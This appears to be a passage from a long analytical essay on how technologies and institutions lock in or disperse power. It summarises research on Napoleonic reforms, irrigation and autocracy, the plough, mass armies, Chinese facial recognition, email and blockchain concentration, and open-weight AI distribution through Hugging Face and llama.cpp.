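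West of the Elbe, about 8 per cent of people lived in towns of more than 5,000 in 1750, both in the territories that France later ruled and in those it did not. By 1900 the share was 44 per cent in the territories France had ruled and 36 per cent in the others. After allowing for lasting differences between territories, Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that 19 years of French rule, the longest in their data, added about 12 percentage points by 1900. That estimate is not statistically significant by itself, and the combined effect for all years after 1800 is significant only in some versions of the analysis, which is unsurprising with 13 territories. The evidence that the French reforms did no lasting economic harm is stronger than the evidence that they helped.

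After Napoleon's defeat in 1815, the reforms lasted in some places but not in others, and the main difference was who held office. Most of the Rhineland went to Prussia, and a new local elite, which owed its position to the reforms, fought successfully to keep the French legal codes. In Hanover, Brunswick and Hesse-Kassel, the old dynasties returned and reversed most of the changes. Brunswick brought back its guilds in 1815 and did not abolish them again until 1864.

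Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that the French succeeded because they changed so much at once that a full return to the old order was impossible. This agrees with Acemoglu and Robinson's model, in which a limited reform can leave an elite's advantages intact, but Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence for their explanation. Prussia and Baden carried out some of the same reforms without French rule, partly because they feared it. By 1900 all the territories had the reforms, so the legal differences that invasion created lasted less than a century, whereas the old order had lasted for centuries.

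### Farming methods and political power

The historian Karl Wittfogel argued in *Oriental Despotism* (1957) that large irrigation systems needed a strong central authority, which could then dominate the farmers who depended on the water. Scholars have rejected much of his theory, including the claim that irrigation gave rise to the first states, which existed centuries before large canals. In *Irrigation and Autocracy* (2012), Bentzen, Kaarsen and Wingender tested the narrower claim that places with a history of irrigated farming are more autocratic today.

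A country's irrigation potential is the share of its arable land where irrigation would more than double the harvest, estimated from United Nations data on soil, temperature, sunlight and rainfall. The share is 1 for Egypt, 0.42 for Argentina and 0 for the United Kingdom. Building canals doesn't change a country's irrigation potential, so a tendency of autocrats to build more canals can't explain a link between irrigation potential and autocracy.

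Bentzen and colleagues compared countries' irrigation potential with their scores on the Polity index, which runs from −10 (least democratic) to +10 (most democratic). Across 160 countries, those with full potential scored on average 9.7 points lower than those with none. The difference fell to 5.8 points when they allowed for differences between continents, and was around 7 in most later versions. It changed little when they allowed for oil production or present income. Their 2017 article puts the difference at about six points and reports similar results across regions within countries.

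Irrigation could have strengthened rulers in several ways. A guard at the head of a canal could cut off a village's water, which was impossible where farmers relied on rain. Irrigation also made harvests more predictable. Egyptian officials could estimate the crop from the height of the Nile flood and set taxes in advance, so the ruler had less need to bargain with taxpayers. A landlord who knew how much water a plot had received could tell whether the tenant had worked hard. Bentzen and colleagues think that elites who gained wealth and control in these ways were later better able to resist democracy.

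Haber, in *Where Does Democracy Thrive*, gives more weight to rainfall. Where it was moderate, many small farmers could produce a surplus and trade with others whose crops had failed. Farmers who share a source of irrigation water lose their crops at the same time. In the data Bentzen and colleagues used, however, rainfall no longer predicted democracy once they controlled for irrigation potential.

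The argument's last step, from landed elites to autocracy, is its weakest. *Landowners and Democracy* points out that Britain became a democracy despite its powerful landowners, and eventually with their support. Landed elites in Colombia, Pakistan, Thailand and Venezuela have also backed moves towards democracy.

Present-day irrigation is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Bentzen and colleagues think it implausible that Sweden would turn autocratic if its climate became like Egypt's, since farming is now such a small part of its economy. They attribute the effect to power structures that formed when most people farmed. Wingender went too far in an interview with ScienceNordic by saying that North African countries are less democratic than European ones largely because of the kind of farming they had. Irrigation potential on its own accounts for 23 per cent of the variation in democracy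 between countries, and the two regions differ in many other ways.

A regime can also preserve a way of using technology. *Autocratic Regime Maintenance and Phasing Out Irrigation Water Subsidies in Iran* (Jamali Jaghdani and Kvartiuk, 2026) argues that the Iranian government's concern for political stability entrenches cheap irrigation water and makes reform harder. As a result, farmers keep pumping too much groundwater. This reverses Wittfogel's argument, because the regime helps to lock in the technology.

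Irrigation doesn't require a despot, either. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom described farmers who ran their own canals. Bentzen and colleagues accept that this is possible but say such arrangements tend to be short-lived, and that rulers could take them over when property rights were insecure. But some of Ostrom's examples have lasted a long time. Farmers around Valencia in Spain have governed their canals for more than 500 years.

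*The Origin of the State* (Mayshar, Moav and Pascali, 2022) applies the idea of a taxable harvest to a much earlier period. It argues that whether anyone could seize the crop mattered more to the rise of rulers than whether farming produced a surplus, which is the usual explanation. Wheat ripens at a known time and keeps for months in a granary, where a tax collector can find it. Cassava is harder to seize because a family can leave it in the ground until they want to eat it, and it rots within days of being dug up.

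Joram Mayshar and his colleagues used several data sets spanning thousands of years and found that growing cereals led to more hierarchy, while more productive land had no similar effect. Mayshar told the University of Warwick that hierarchy was more likely to emerge where cereals had a greater advantage over tubers. Cereals are still the world's main source of food, but few governments now depend on grain taxes, since they can tax wages and sales instead. Cereals may have helped lock in a division between rulers who tax and subjects who pay, but they did not determine which families or countries ruled.

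Summarising this research, Mayshar and colleagues say that differences in development between places were remarkably persistent until 1500, when European colonisation began to reverse the ranking of the colonies. But ancient differences still explain much of today's inequality once researchers account for migration, which suggests that migrants took something with them that mattered more than the land they left.

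Research on the plough supports this idea. Ploughing takes more upper-body strength than hoeing, and the economist Ester Boserup argued in 1970 that it led men to specialise in farm work and women in work at home. Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn tested her theory in *On the Origins of Gender Roles* (2013) by linking records of traditional farming methods to the countries where the farmers' descendants now live. Women's participation in the labour force in 2000 was about 15 percentage points lower where everyone's ancestors had used the plough than where nobody's had. Plough use was less strongly related to women's share of political positions. The economists also used the land's suitability for crops that benefit from ploughing, such as wheat, to check that attitudes to women had not determined the choice of tool.

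"On the Origins of Gender Roles: Women and the Plough" also examines the children of immigrants in Europe and the United States. They lived under the same laws as their neighbours, and few had ever used a plough. Yet those whose families came from plough-using societies tended to hold less equal views of women's roles. This is good evidence that a belief can outlast both the technology and the society that produced it. But such beliefs do not make unequal outcomes permanent. Swedish farmers used ploughs for centuries, and Sweden now has one of the highest rates of female employment in the world.

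### Whether neighbouring places count as separate evidence

The economic historian Morgan Kelly has argued that many findings about the lasting effects of history may be accidents of geography. The usual statistical methods treat each place as a separate piece of evidence. But neighbouring countries often share a climate, a religion and a history of conquest, so they tend to be alike even if the cause being studied has no effect. Suppose 20 countries fall into four groups and are nearly identical within each group. A researcher who counts them as 20 separate cases, rather than about four, will report a margin of error less than half as wide as it should be.

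In *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), Kelly took 27 studies from leading journals and replaced the historical cause in each with artificial noise, which was random except that nearby places had similar values. The noise often explained the modern outcome better than the real history had. In *Understanding Persistence* (2020), he added simple controls for broad geographical trends to 25 studies. The estimated effects typically fell by more than half, and most of the well-known results were no longer statistically significant. Studies with a credible natural experiment did no better than those that made simple comparisons.

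The irrigation study looks vulnerable to this criticism, because the countries with the highest potential form a belt from North Africa to Central Asia. The estimate fell from 9.7 to 5.8 points when Bentzen and colleagues allowed for differences between continents, as we would expect if Kelly is right. Still, the smaller estimate remained highly significant, and they found a similar pattern among pre-industrial societies described by ethnographers.

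There are good replies to Kelly. Neighbouring places may be alike because an institution spread from one to the next, so controlling for region can remove a true effect along with a false one. A result that loses statistical significance may still be true. In the mita study, for example, the estimated effect on consumption stays about the same size under the most flexible control for location, and only the uncertainty grows. Comparing children of immigrants within one city also removes differences in where they live, although their parents' countries of origin may still be neighbours.

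Kelly's criticism is a strong reason to distrust the exact size of these effects, especially in comparisons of whole countries. It is a weaker objection to evidence about how an effect was passed on over time, such as records of where haciendas stood in 1689.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by comparing a country with its own past. Ciccone (2018), in *Democratic Tipping Points*, studied unusual rainfall in the world's most agricultural countries. Low rainfall reduced the harvest only in the same year, but authoritarian regimes that experienced it were more likely to be democratic three, five and ten years later. A temporary event can therefore cause a lasting change of regime, so autocracy in farming countries looks less firmly locked in than the research on irrigation might suggest.

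### What mass armies left behind

In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied how technology affected the number of soldiers a state could use, drawing on thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. Before railways, a commander could not feed a very large army for long, because it soon exhausted the food available nearby. Trains could carry both the soldiers and their food. Onorato and his colleagues found that railways greatly increased the size of armies, whereas the French Revolution, which many historians treat as the turning point, had little effect on mobilisation.

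In the late twentieth century, governments acquired missiles and aircraft that could strike precisely from a distance. They then had less need for millions of infantrymen, and their armies shrank. These weapons removed the military importance of railways, which shows that a technology can remain in wide use after it has lost its effect on power.

A government that needs millions of soldiers has a reason to offer their families something in return. Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men in 1918, at the end of a war in which it had conscripted many who could not vote. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting teenagers to fight in Vietnam. Scheve and Stasavage argue in other work that mass mobilisation also led to much higher taxes on the rich, because voters thought it unfair to conscript men without also taxing wealth more.

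Britain and the United States have kept the right to vote since giving up their mass armies. Britain discharged its last conscripts in 1963, and the United States ended the draft in 1973. High taxes on the rich have proved much less durable. The top rate of American federal income tax was 94 per cent in 1944 and is now 37 per cent.

The difference probably comes from how each gain was entrenched. People who have the vote can use it against any politician who tries to take it away, and in the American case removing it would also require a constitutional amendment. A legislature can cut a tax rate with an ordinary law, and the few people who pay the top rate have the motive and the money to lobby for a cut. Railways may have helped ordinary people win these gains, but whether people kept the gains depended on institutions.

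Mass armies were only one cause of these changes, and they did not always bring democracy. The Soviet Union and Nazi Germany had enormous conscript armies. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without needing them as soldiers. Switzerland conscripted its men throughout the twentieth century but did not let women vote in national elections until 1971.

### Surveillance and the regime that buys it

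Facial recognition can reduce the number of people a government needs to watch a crowd. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman studied the use of facial recognition in China to see whether a technology and an autocratic regime can strengthen each other. They combined news reports of more than 9,000 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with records of nearly three million government contracts.

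After unrest in their area, local authorities bought more facial-recognition technology. To test whether the technology reduced unrest, the economists used the weather, because people are less likely to protest in bad weather. Weather that normally brought people onto the streets led to less unrest in places that had already bought more of the technology. This evidence is more convincing than a simple comparison of protests in places with more and fewer cameras, because the police do not control the weather.

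The contracts also helped the companies that won them, which produced about 49 per cent more software in the two years after a first contract than before it. The new products included software for commercial customers, and the companies became more likely to export. One probable reason is that a police contract gives a company access to large amounts of government video, which it can use to train better models. Beraja and his colleagues found no sign that companies without contracts suffered. Unrest therefore led the authorities to make purchases that reduced later unrest and paid for better technology, which they could then buy.

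Facial recognition and the regime that buys it are both still in place, so it is hard to know how much each depends on the other. The plough's effects, by contrast, lasted among people who no longer used it. The Communist Party had governed China for more than sixty years before local police began to buy facial recognition systems, so they can't be the main reason for its survival so far. The study also covers less than a decade, which is too short to establish lock-in. In November 2022, after the study period, people in several heavily monitored Chinese cities protested against Covid restrictions, and the government dropped most of them within weeks.

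Elected governments also buy facial recognition, so the technology does not require an autocracy. Other governments can buy or copy the software, but only the Chinese state controls China's police cameras and the identity records the software uses to match faces to names. Anyone who replaced China's present leaders would inherit the cameras and records. The technology may therefore help preserve a powerful state more reliably than it protects that state's current leaders.

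## Measurements of the internet, email and blockchains

Nobody needs permission to run an email server, mine bitcoin or open a server on the social network Mastodon. The designers meant these systems to work without a central operator, and the technical rules are the same for everyone who joins. If a technology's design alone can keep power dispersed, power should have stayed dispersed in these three systems. Much of the evidence is public, so researchers can measure how much of each system each operator runs.

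### The slow replacement of an internet protocol

A protocol is a set of rules that lets different machines exchange data. Email still travels between servers under the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol, which dates from 1982. The Internet Protocol gives machines numerical addresses and directs data to them. Its fourth version, IPv4, dates from 1981 and allows about 4.3 billion addresses, fewer than one for each person alive. The 1998 specification of IPv6 allows vastly more.

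*18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority* (Ford, 2026) reports that more than half of Google's users (50.10 per cent) reached its services over IPv6 for the first time on 28 March 2026. The average across several sources was 43 per cent, and countries varied widely, with 73 per cent in France and 4 per cent in Egypt. APNIC, which allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, gives a worldwide figure of 42 per cent in *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026). It runs its tests inside online adverts and weights each country by its estimated number of internet users.

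These figures count users rather than traffic. Bush (2026), in *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6*, objected that people watching YouTube do not represent the whole internet, and that IPv6 made up only about 10 per cent of traffic at a large exchange in Seattle. The Seattle figure probably understates IPv6 use because, as Jordi Palet points out in a comment on APNIC's article, large content companies keep copies of popular videos inside internet providers' networks. A video may cross an exchange once and then reach thousands of viewers.

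IPv4 has lasted partly because it cannot communicate directly with IPv6. Early adopters of IPv6 still needed IPv4 to reach everyone else, the same network effect that keeps a railway gauge in use. APNIC adds that companies with working IPv4 networks wanted a return on what they had spent. These companies also found ways to let many devices share one IPv4 address.

IPv4 shows strong path lock-in, but this has protected older companies very little. Organisations that received large blocks of IPv4 addresses early have a real advantage, because they can now sell them. But Reliance Jio, which relied heavily on IPv6 for its Indian mobile network, launched in 2016 and became the country's largest mobile operator within four years.

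### Who receives the mail

When someone sends an email to a company, the sending server looks up the company's domain name, such as example.org, in a public directory. It finds an MX record, which names the server that accepts the company's mail. The company can point this record at its own machine or at an outside provider.

In *Who's Got Your Mail?*, Liu, Akiwate and colleagues (2021) used these records to find out who handled mail for 93,538 domains that stayed popular from 2017 to 2021. The records alone can mislead. For example, one company's record named a server under its own domain, but the server that answered identified itself as Google's. They therefore also checked the greeting and security certificate that each server sent. On hand-labelled samples, this method was right at least 97 per cent of the time, while the records alone were right for only 40 per cent of one sample of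 .com domains.

Google's share of the popular domains rose from 26.2 to 28.5 per cent in those four years, and Microsoft's from 7.9 to 10.8 per cent. The share of domains that ran their own servers fell from 11.7 to 7.9 per cent. Of those that gave up their own servers, more than a quarter moved to Google or Microsoft.

A newer count suggests the trend has continued. Berezin (2026), in *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*, found that 44.6 per cent of popular domains with mail ran their own mail servers in 2016, but only 22.4 per cent did in July 2026. The fall is more reliable than either percentage. Berezin, who works for a marketing company, identifies providers by the server names in MX records, so he probably counts some outsourced mail as self-run, and his source of popular domains changed in 2022.

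Google and Microsoft look less dominant in a count that includes obscure domains. DNS Archive's *State of Email DNS 2026* (2026) covers about 30 million domains, many of them presumably small websites that use their web host's email service. Toorop's *Who is "really" running email?* instead counts how often people look up each provider through Quad9, a public directory service. This gives more weight to domains that receive a lot of mail.

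| Measurement | What it counts | Google | Microsoft | Self-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, June 2021 | 93,538 long-popular domains | 28.5% | 10.8% | 7.9% |
| Berezin, July 2026 | About 659,000 popular domains | 21.8% | 16.8% | 22.4% |
| DNS Archive, 2026 | About 30 million domains | 12.0% | 9.6% | Not given |
| Toorop | Lookups through Quad9 | 11.1% | 14.6% | 14.4% |

MX records show only where a message first arrives, and other companies may handle it along the way. Li, Lu and colleagues' *Understanding and Characterizing Intermediate Paths of Email Delivery* examines 105 million legitimate messages that reached a large Chinese provider in 2024 after passing through at least one intermediate server. Microsoft helped deliver about 70 per cent of them. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all the firms' market shares, was 40 per cent. The paper classes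 anything above 25 per cent, the value for four equal firms, as highly concentrated. The sample excludes messages that went directly from sender to recipient, so Microsoft's share of all email is probably much lower.

European countries have kept more of their email with local firms. Seijsener (2025), in *From Diversity to Dominance*, studied nearly all the domains under the country codes of Estonia, France, Slovakia, Sweden and Switzerland, and found that the largest email provider in each was a domestic company. But the five largest providers together held from 29 per cent of domains in Slovakia to 70 per cent in Estonia, and their share was growing in every country.

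### Why equal rules favour large operators

Suppose it costs £20,000 a year in staff time to keep a mail server secure and free of spam. A firm with 50 employees pays £400 per employee, while a provider with a million users pays 2p per user. The protocol works the same way for both servers, but the firm saves money by closing its own.

The engineer Mark Nottingham describes how this happened to email in *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards* (RFC 9518, 2023). As spam increased, the measures against it became more complex, and running a mail server took more expertise. Each operator also decides for itself what counts as spam. If Google's filters reject mail from a small server, that server's users lose contact with many of the people they write to, whereas a small server that rejects mail from Google affects few people besides its own users.

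Google and Yahoo used this advantage in 2024, when they began requiring bulk senders to publish a DMARC record, which specifies how receiving servers should handle messages that may be forged. Berezin found that many more domains published one afterwards. Most did only the minimum, and in July 2026 fewer than half of the 458,467 domains with a record used it to request that receivers quarantine or reject all suspect mail. Even so, the two companies had changed what other people's servers did without a vote by any standards body.

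A provider's home government gains some power too. Google or Microsoft handled the mail of 65 per cent of the popular Brazilian domains that Liu and colleagues studied. American law can require both companies to hand over customers' emails, even if the customer is Brazilian and the data is stored outside the United States.

### Mining and staking

A blockchain such as Bitcoin is a shared record of payments. Miners use computers to compete to add the next batch of payments, called a block, and the winner receives new coins and fees. A miner with 1 per cent of the network's computing power has a 1 per cent chance of winning each time, so the rule favours nobody. But the total reward does not rise when miners buy more machines.

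Suppose 1,000 identical mining machines share £10,000 a day, or £10 each. A large miner with cheap electricity can run a machine for £6 a day, while a small one pays £9. Both make money at first, and the large miner spends its bigger profit on more machines. Once there are 1,250 machines, each earns £8. The small miner then loses £1 a day on every machine and has to stop.

Small miners also band together because mining rewards are random. Bitcoin produces a block about every ten minutes, so someone with a hundred-thousandth of the computing power would win one roughly every two years, and would have about a 59 per cent chance of earning nothing in a given year. Most miners therefore join a pool, which shares its members' winnings in proportion to their work. The pool's operator usually chooses which payments go into its blocks.

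Researchers can count each pool's blocks because pools normally label them. They summarise the results in several ways, and *Measuring Decentralization in Bitcoin and Ethereum using Multiple Metrics and Granularities* (2021) compares three:

- The Gini coefficient measures inequality, and is 0 when all miners are the same size. It can mislead, because two miners with half the power each would also score 0.
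- Shannon entropy is higher when power is spread over more miners. If each miner's share is *p*, it is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, which gives 0 for a single miner and 2 for four equal ones.
- The Nakamoto coefficient is the smallest number of miners who together have more than half the power.

On all three measures, Bitcoin mining in 2019 was less concentrated than mining on Ethereum, the second-largest blockchain, though Ethereum's concentration changed less over time.

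Mining in both Bitcoin and Ethereum was already concentrated by 2018. In *Decentralization in Bitcoin and Ethereum Networks*, Gencer, Basu and colleagues (2018) found that the four largest Bitcoin miners, counting each pool as one miner, had more than 53 per cent of the average mining power. The three largest Ethereum miners had 61 per cent. In 2025 two pools, Foundry USA and AntPool, together often produced about half of Bitcoin's blocks.

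A pool's operator has less power than the pool's share suggests, because members own the machines and can move to another pool within minutes. When the pool GHash.io briefly reached half of Bitcoin's mining power in 2014, many members left, and it later closed. But ownership of the machines is concentrated too. The economists Igor Makarov and Antoinette Schoar traced the payments that pools made to their members, and estimated in 2021 that about 50 miners controlled close to half of Bitcoin's mining capacity.

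Ethereum stopped using miners in September 2022. People now deposit at least 32 ether, Ethereum's currency, to run a validator, and the network chooses validators at random to add blocks. One company can run thousands of validators, so counting them is a poor way to estimate how many people control the network. Lido, a service that pools customers' deposits, divides the work of running validators among several operators. It held about a third of all deposited ether in 2023 and about a quarter in 2025, which is evidence that a lead of this kind can shrink.

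### Federated social networks

Mastodon resembles Twitter, but it runs on thousands of independent servers, and users of one can follow users of another, an arrangement called federation. *Challenges in the Decentralised Web* (Raman, Joglekar and colleagues, 2019) reports that, among 4,328 servers tracked from April 2017 to July 2018, the largest 5 per cent had 90.6 per cent of the users. The paper's summary gives a much lower figure, with 10 per cent of servers hosting almost half of the users, so the degree of concentration is uncertain. The paper also reports that the loss of ten servers could remove 62.7 per cent of all posts.

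Many of the servers rented space from the same few hosting companies. One connected network of followers included 92 per cent of users. Failures at five hosting networks would have cut this share to 46 per cent, although no single person ran all the affected servers.

The administrator of a Mastodon server decides what its users may post and which other servers they can reach, and a few people had this authority over most users. Users could move to another server, and often had to, because more than a fifth of the servers disappeared permanently during the study. Mastodon now lets people take their followers to a new server, but not their old posts.

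Bluesky, a newer rival, separates the tasks that a Mastodon server combines. One company can store a user's posts while another filters them or chooses which to display. Users can also move their posts and followers to another host. Bluesky has let outsiders host accounts since early 2024, but the company still hosted nearly all of them at the end of 2025. Most people had little reason to move while they were satisfied with the service, so their right to leave remains largely untested.

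### What technical standards can do

Nottingham calls an internet function centralised when one organisation or a small group can exclusively "observe, capture, control, or extract rent from" its use. He argues that open standards may be necessary to prevent this but are not sufficient, because the causes are often economic or legal. (He was giving his own view, not that of the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that sets many of the internet's standards.)

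Nobody has to follow a standard. XMPP, an open chat protocol, lets users of different services exchange messages, but many of the largest services that adopted it did not allow this. Refusing to approve a protocol because it might lead to centralisation would also achieve little, since companies can build closed services on almost any protocol.

Decentralising one part of a system can also move control to another part. The machines that run a blockchain may belong to thousands of people who all depend on a few programmers for their software. Some functions need a single authority. If two organisations could each assign the name example.org to a different owner, nobody would know where a message to that address should go.

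Standards can still limit what powerful companies can do. Network operators could once read and alter most web pages in transit. Encryption has largely ended this, though operators can still block pages. Nottingham also recommends that standards make it easy to switch providers, which requires several competing versions of the software and a specification complete enough for one to replace another. Governments can compel a dominant company to cooperate if it refuses. The European Union's Digital Markets Act, for example, requires the largest messaging services to connect with rivals that request it.

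### Whether power moved while the technology stayed the same

Email seems to have kept the same protocol while control over its servers passed from many organisations to a few. Gmail began in 2004, when the protocol was already 22 years old. If the protocol is compatible with both distributions of power, it cannot have locked in either.

Engineers added spam filters, authentication rules and web-based mailboxes to the original email protocol, and these additions favoured large providers. Because the technology changed, email is a less clean test. But people can build new layers on any open protocol, so anyone predicting that a protocol will keep power dispersed has to account for those layers too.

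Most Bitcoin mining took place in China until the government banned it in 2021. Many miners then moved their machines abroad, and the United States became the leading location, while Bitcoin's rules stayed the same. Power over mining shifted between countries, but mining remained an industry of large operators. The technology may help to keep it that way, since cheap electricity and scale make mining more profitable, but it does not determine who the large operators are.

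Open protocols have nevertheless kept some powers dispersed. An organisation that owns its domain can leave Google by changing its MX record, and people can keep writing to the same addresses. Moving years of stored mail takes more work, and someone whose address ends in gmail.com has to give it up to leave. WhatsApp's owner can change the terms for more than two billion users at once, and most of them would lose touch with their contacts if they left. Email would probably be more concentrated if one company had owned the protocol from the start.

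Bitcoin miners with more than half of the computing power would still have limited control over the system. They could block payments or reverse their own recent ones, but could not spend other people's coins or create extra ones, because users' computers would reject the invalid blocks. In 2017 companies with most of the mining power supported a plan to double the size of Bitcoin's blocks. Many users and developers refused to adopt the new software, and the organisers cancelled the change.

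People who lose such a dispute can copy the code and the record of payments and start a separate network, called a fork. Supporters of larger blocks had already done this in August 2017, when they created Bitcoin Cash. Everyone who held bitcoin received the same number of new coins, but most users and businesses stayed with the original, and Bitcoin Cash is worth a small fraction as much. When Ethereum replaced mining in 2022, some miners kept a copy of the old system running, but few users joined them. Ethereum's developers and users had made the miners' machines useless to the network, even though the miners had controlled all of its computing power the day before.

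## What download and repository data show about open-weight AI

Anyone can copy an open-weight model, just as anyone can copy Bitcoin's code, but using the copy requires a suitable chip and a program that can run the model on it. Several companies and volunteer groups control what users need. Public records of downloads and code changes help show who they are and how quickly they have replaced one another.

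### The layers between a model and its user

Someone who wants to run one of the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models on her laptop will probably get it from Hugging Face, the largest model hub (a website where developers publish models for others to download). Somebody has to convert the model's weights into a file that her program can read. One popular program, llama.cpp, uses a format called GGUF, which stores the weights together with the information needed to interpret them. The program then passes the calculations to the chip through software written for that kind of chip. For Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), this software is CUDA, which Nvidia owns.

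The conversion often compresses the model too. To produce each token (a word or part of a word), the program has to move billions of weights from memory to the processor. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) explains that this can take longer than the arithmetic. Quantisation reduces the amount of data to move by storing each weight in fewer bits, with some loss of accuracy. A model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, but only 3.5 at 4 bits. A laptop that can move 50 gigabytes a second could produce at most about 4 tokens a second with the 16-bit version and 14 with the 4-bit version.

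| Layer | Leading example | Who controls it | What a user can do instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Nvidia's GPUs | Nvidia | Buy from AMD, Apple, Intel or Huawei, or use an ordinary processor |
| Chip software | CUDA | Nvidia | Use another maker's software, or Vulkan, which works with many makes of chip |
| Model hub | Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which Nvidia has agreed to buy | Get a copy of the model elsewhere |
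| File format | GGUF | The maintainers of llama.cpp | Convert the weights into another format |
| Program | llama.cpp | The same maintainers, though anyone may copy and change the code | Use another program or start a fork |

### How to count downloads

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) uses Hugging Face's internal logs to study 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025. It excludes models with fewer than 200 downloads, which made up more than half of the models on the hub but only 2.4 per cent of downloads, and counts at most one download of a model per user per day.

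Even after this, old models looked implausibly popular because automated software keeps downloading them. One widely used program, for example, downloads a small Meta model whenever its developers test a change. For most of their results, Shayne Longpre and his colleagues therefore counted only downloads made within a year of a model's creation.

Longpre and colleagues also had to decide who gets the credit when someone downloads an adapted model. If a volunteer compresses one of Meta's models and publishes the result, a download could count for the volunteer or for Meta. They used both methods in different parts of the study.

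They measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index and the Gini coefficient, which researchers also use for email and blockchains. The two can move in opposite directions. If four developers each have a quarter of all downloads, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 4 × 0.25², or 0.25, and the Gini coefficient is 0. If 96 hobbyists then join and take 4 per cent of downloads between them, the original four keep 24 per cent each. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index falls slightly, to 0.23, but the Gini coefficient rises to 0.92 because 4 per cent of the developers now have 96 per cent of the downloads. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is the better guide to the four leaders' dominance, since they have lost very little.

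### Changes of leadership since 2020

Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40 to 60 per cent of downloads, and the 100 most popular developers for more than 90 per cent. Most of the popular models turned text or images into numbers that other programs could use for searching and sorting, rather than generating new content.

The release of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, in August 2022 made downloads less concentrated among the top developers. Models of its type went from less than 1 per cent of downloads to 20 per cent in about a year. Volunteers produced thousands of small add-ons that let Stable Diffusion generate images in particular styles, and making these took far less computing power than training a new model. Developers outside the top 20 went from 20 per cent of downloads to more than half. Companies of all kinds had 69 per cent of downloads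 up to 2022 but 37 per cent in 2025, while the share of people with no declared organisation rose from 17 to 39 per cent.

Chinese companies then increased their share of downloads with models that generate text and work through problems step by step. Among models less than a year old in August 2025, DeepSeek and Qwen together had 14 per cent of downloads. Chinese organisations had 17.1 per cent and American ones 15.8 per cent, the first time China had been ahead. Concentration, which had fallen sharply by 2024, began to rise again.

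China's lead over the United States is too small to mean much. Longpre and colleagues did not assign individual users to countries, and those users' models received a third of the downloads. The ranking also appears to credit whoever published an adapted model, so a download of a compressed American model may not have counted as American. The evidence for the decline of Google, Meta and OpenAI is stronger, because the decline also appears when downloads of adapted models are credited to the original developers.

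Newer evidence suggests that Chinese developers have stayed prominent. Lee and colleagues found that by March 2026, llama.cpp supported 36 model designs from Chinese companies and 18 from large American technology companies. The Chinese companies had added nine of their designs in the last quarter of 2025 and seven in the first quarter of 2026. These figures count designs, some of which may have very few users.

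### Repackagers and missing training data

The most downloaded publisher of recent models was lmstudio-community, with 16.4 per cent of downloads. This group mainly converts other developers' models into files that are easy to run on a personal computer. Together with two similar groups, it had more than 22 per cent of recent downloads. Longpre and colleagues compare these intermediaries to cloud providers, because they determine which models ordinary users can easily run.

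Intermediaries that convert open-weight models probably have less power than the comparison with cloud providers implies. A cloud provider owns data centres that would cost billions to replace, whereas anyone with the original weights and a free conversion program can repeat an intermediary's work. Popular intermediaries can draw attention to a model by converting it quickly, but they can't stop others from converting it too.

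Longpre and colleagues also paid annotators to examine 2,875 of the most popular models, which made up about half of all downloads. Up to 2022, 79.3 per cent of downloads were of models whose training data was named and public. By 2025 the figure was 39 per cent, and models that were only open-weight were downloaded more than models that met the stricter definition of open-source for the first time.

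Part of this fall comes from the way the annotators classified adapted models, because they considered only the data used for the adaptation. A quantised (compressed) copy of BERT, an old Google model with public training data, counted as undisclosed if its page named no further data, even though compression may need none. Quantised models made up about 12 per cent of downloads in 2025, so they can explain at most about 12 points of the 40-point fall. Other adapted models may explain some of the rest. Developers have probably become more secretive, but by less than the headline figures suggest.

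### What downloads leave out

Four of the download study's nine authors work for Hugging Face, which benefits if people see its hub as the centre of open AI. Their access to the company's logs also made the study possible. The public version of their dashboard uses less precise counts and gives slightly different results.

Downloads are a poor measure of power, partly because they don't show how much a model is used. A cloud company may serve a million customers from one download, and other users may never open the models they download. The logs also omit models that their developers had deleted by the time of the study, and copies that people got from other websites. An individual with the username Bingsu had 5.3 per cent of all counted downloads since 2020, compared with 4.6 per cent for Facebook's account, although Meta clearly has more influence over AI.

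The average size of a downloaded model can also mislead. It rose from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, but the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million. Half of all downloads are therefore models small enough to run on a phone, and a minority of users with much better equipment account for most of the increase in the average.

### Who maintains llama.cpp

The programmer Georgi Gerganov started llama.cpp in March 2023 so people could run Meta's LLaMA model without an expensive Nvidia chip. Lee and colleagues examined the 7,681 changes its maintainers had accepted by March 2026. They identified the contributors' employers from email addresses and public profiles, which are often incomplete. Their paper is a preprint, and its reference list still contains placeholder entries.

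Individuals contributed about 65 per cent of the accepted changes in the project's first months but about 30 per cent by 2026. Company employees and the core team made up the difference. The number of changes from individuals may still have risen as the project grew.

The companies that release models do little to make them run on llama.cpp. Lee and colleagues looked at 69 families of models with at least five accepted changes each. The median number of changes from the model's own developer was zero, and developers supplied only 6.7 per cent of the total. The core team and volunteers whose employers are unknown did most of the work, so a company can release its weights openly and still depend on outsiders to make them usable on a laptop.

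In February 2026 Gerganov and his team became employees of Hugging Face. Their small company had money from two investors but no lasting source of income. The code kept its open licence, and the announcement presented the move as a way to secure long-term support. Hugging Face had already helped write the script that converts models from its hub into GGUF files, and the feature that lets llama.cpp download those files directly from the hub.

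Lee and colleagues think this brings Hugging Face close to being a point that everyone must pass through. It is not there yet, because users can load files from any source, and anyone who dislikes the new arrangement can fork llama.cpp's code. But a fork would quickly become less useful unless it had enough skilled people to add support for new models, which appear every few weeks. Bitcoin Cash had a similar problem persuading people to leave the original network, though llama.cpp's users don't need everyone else to leave with them.

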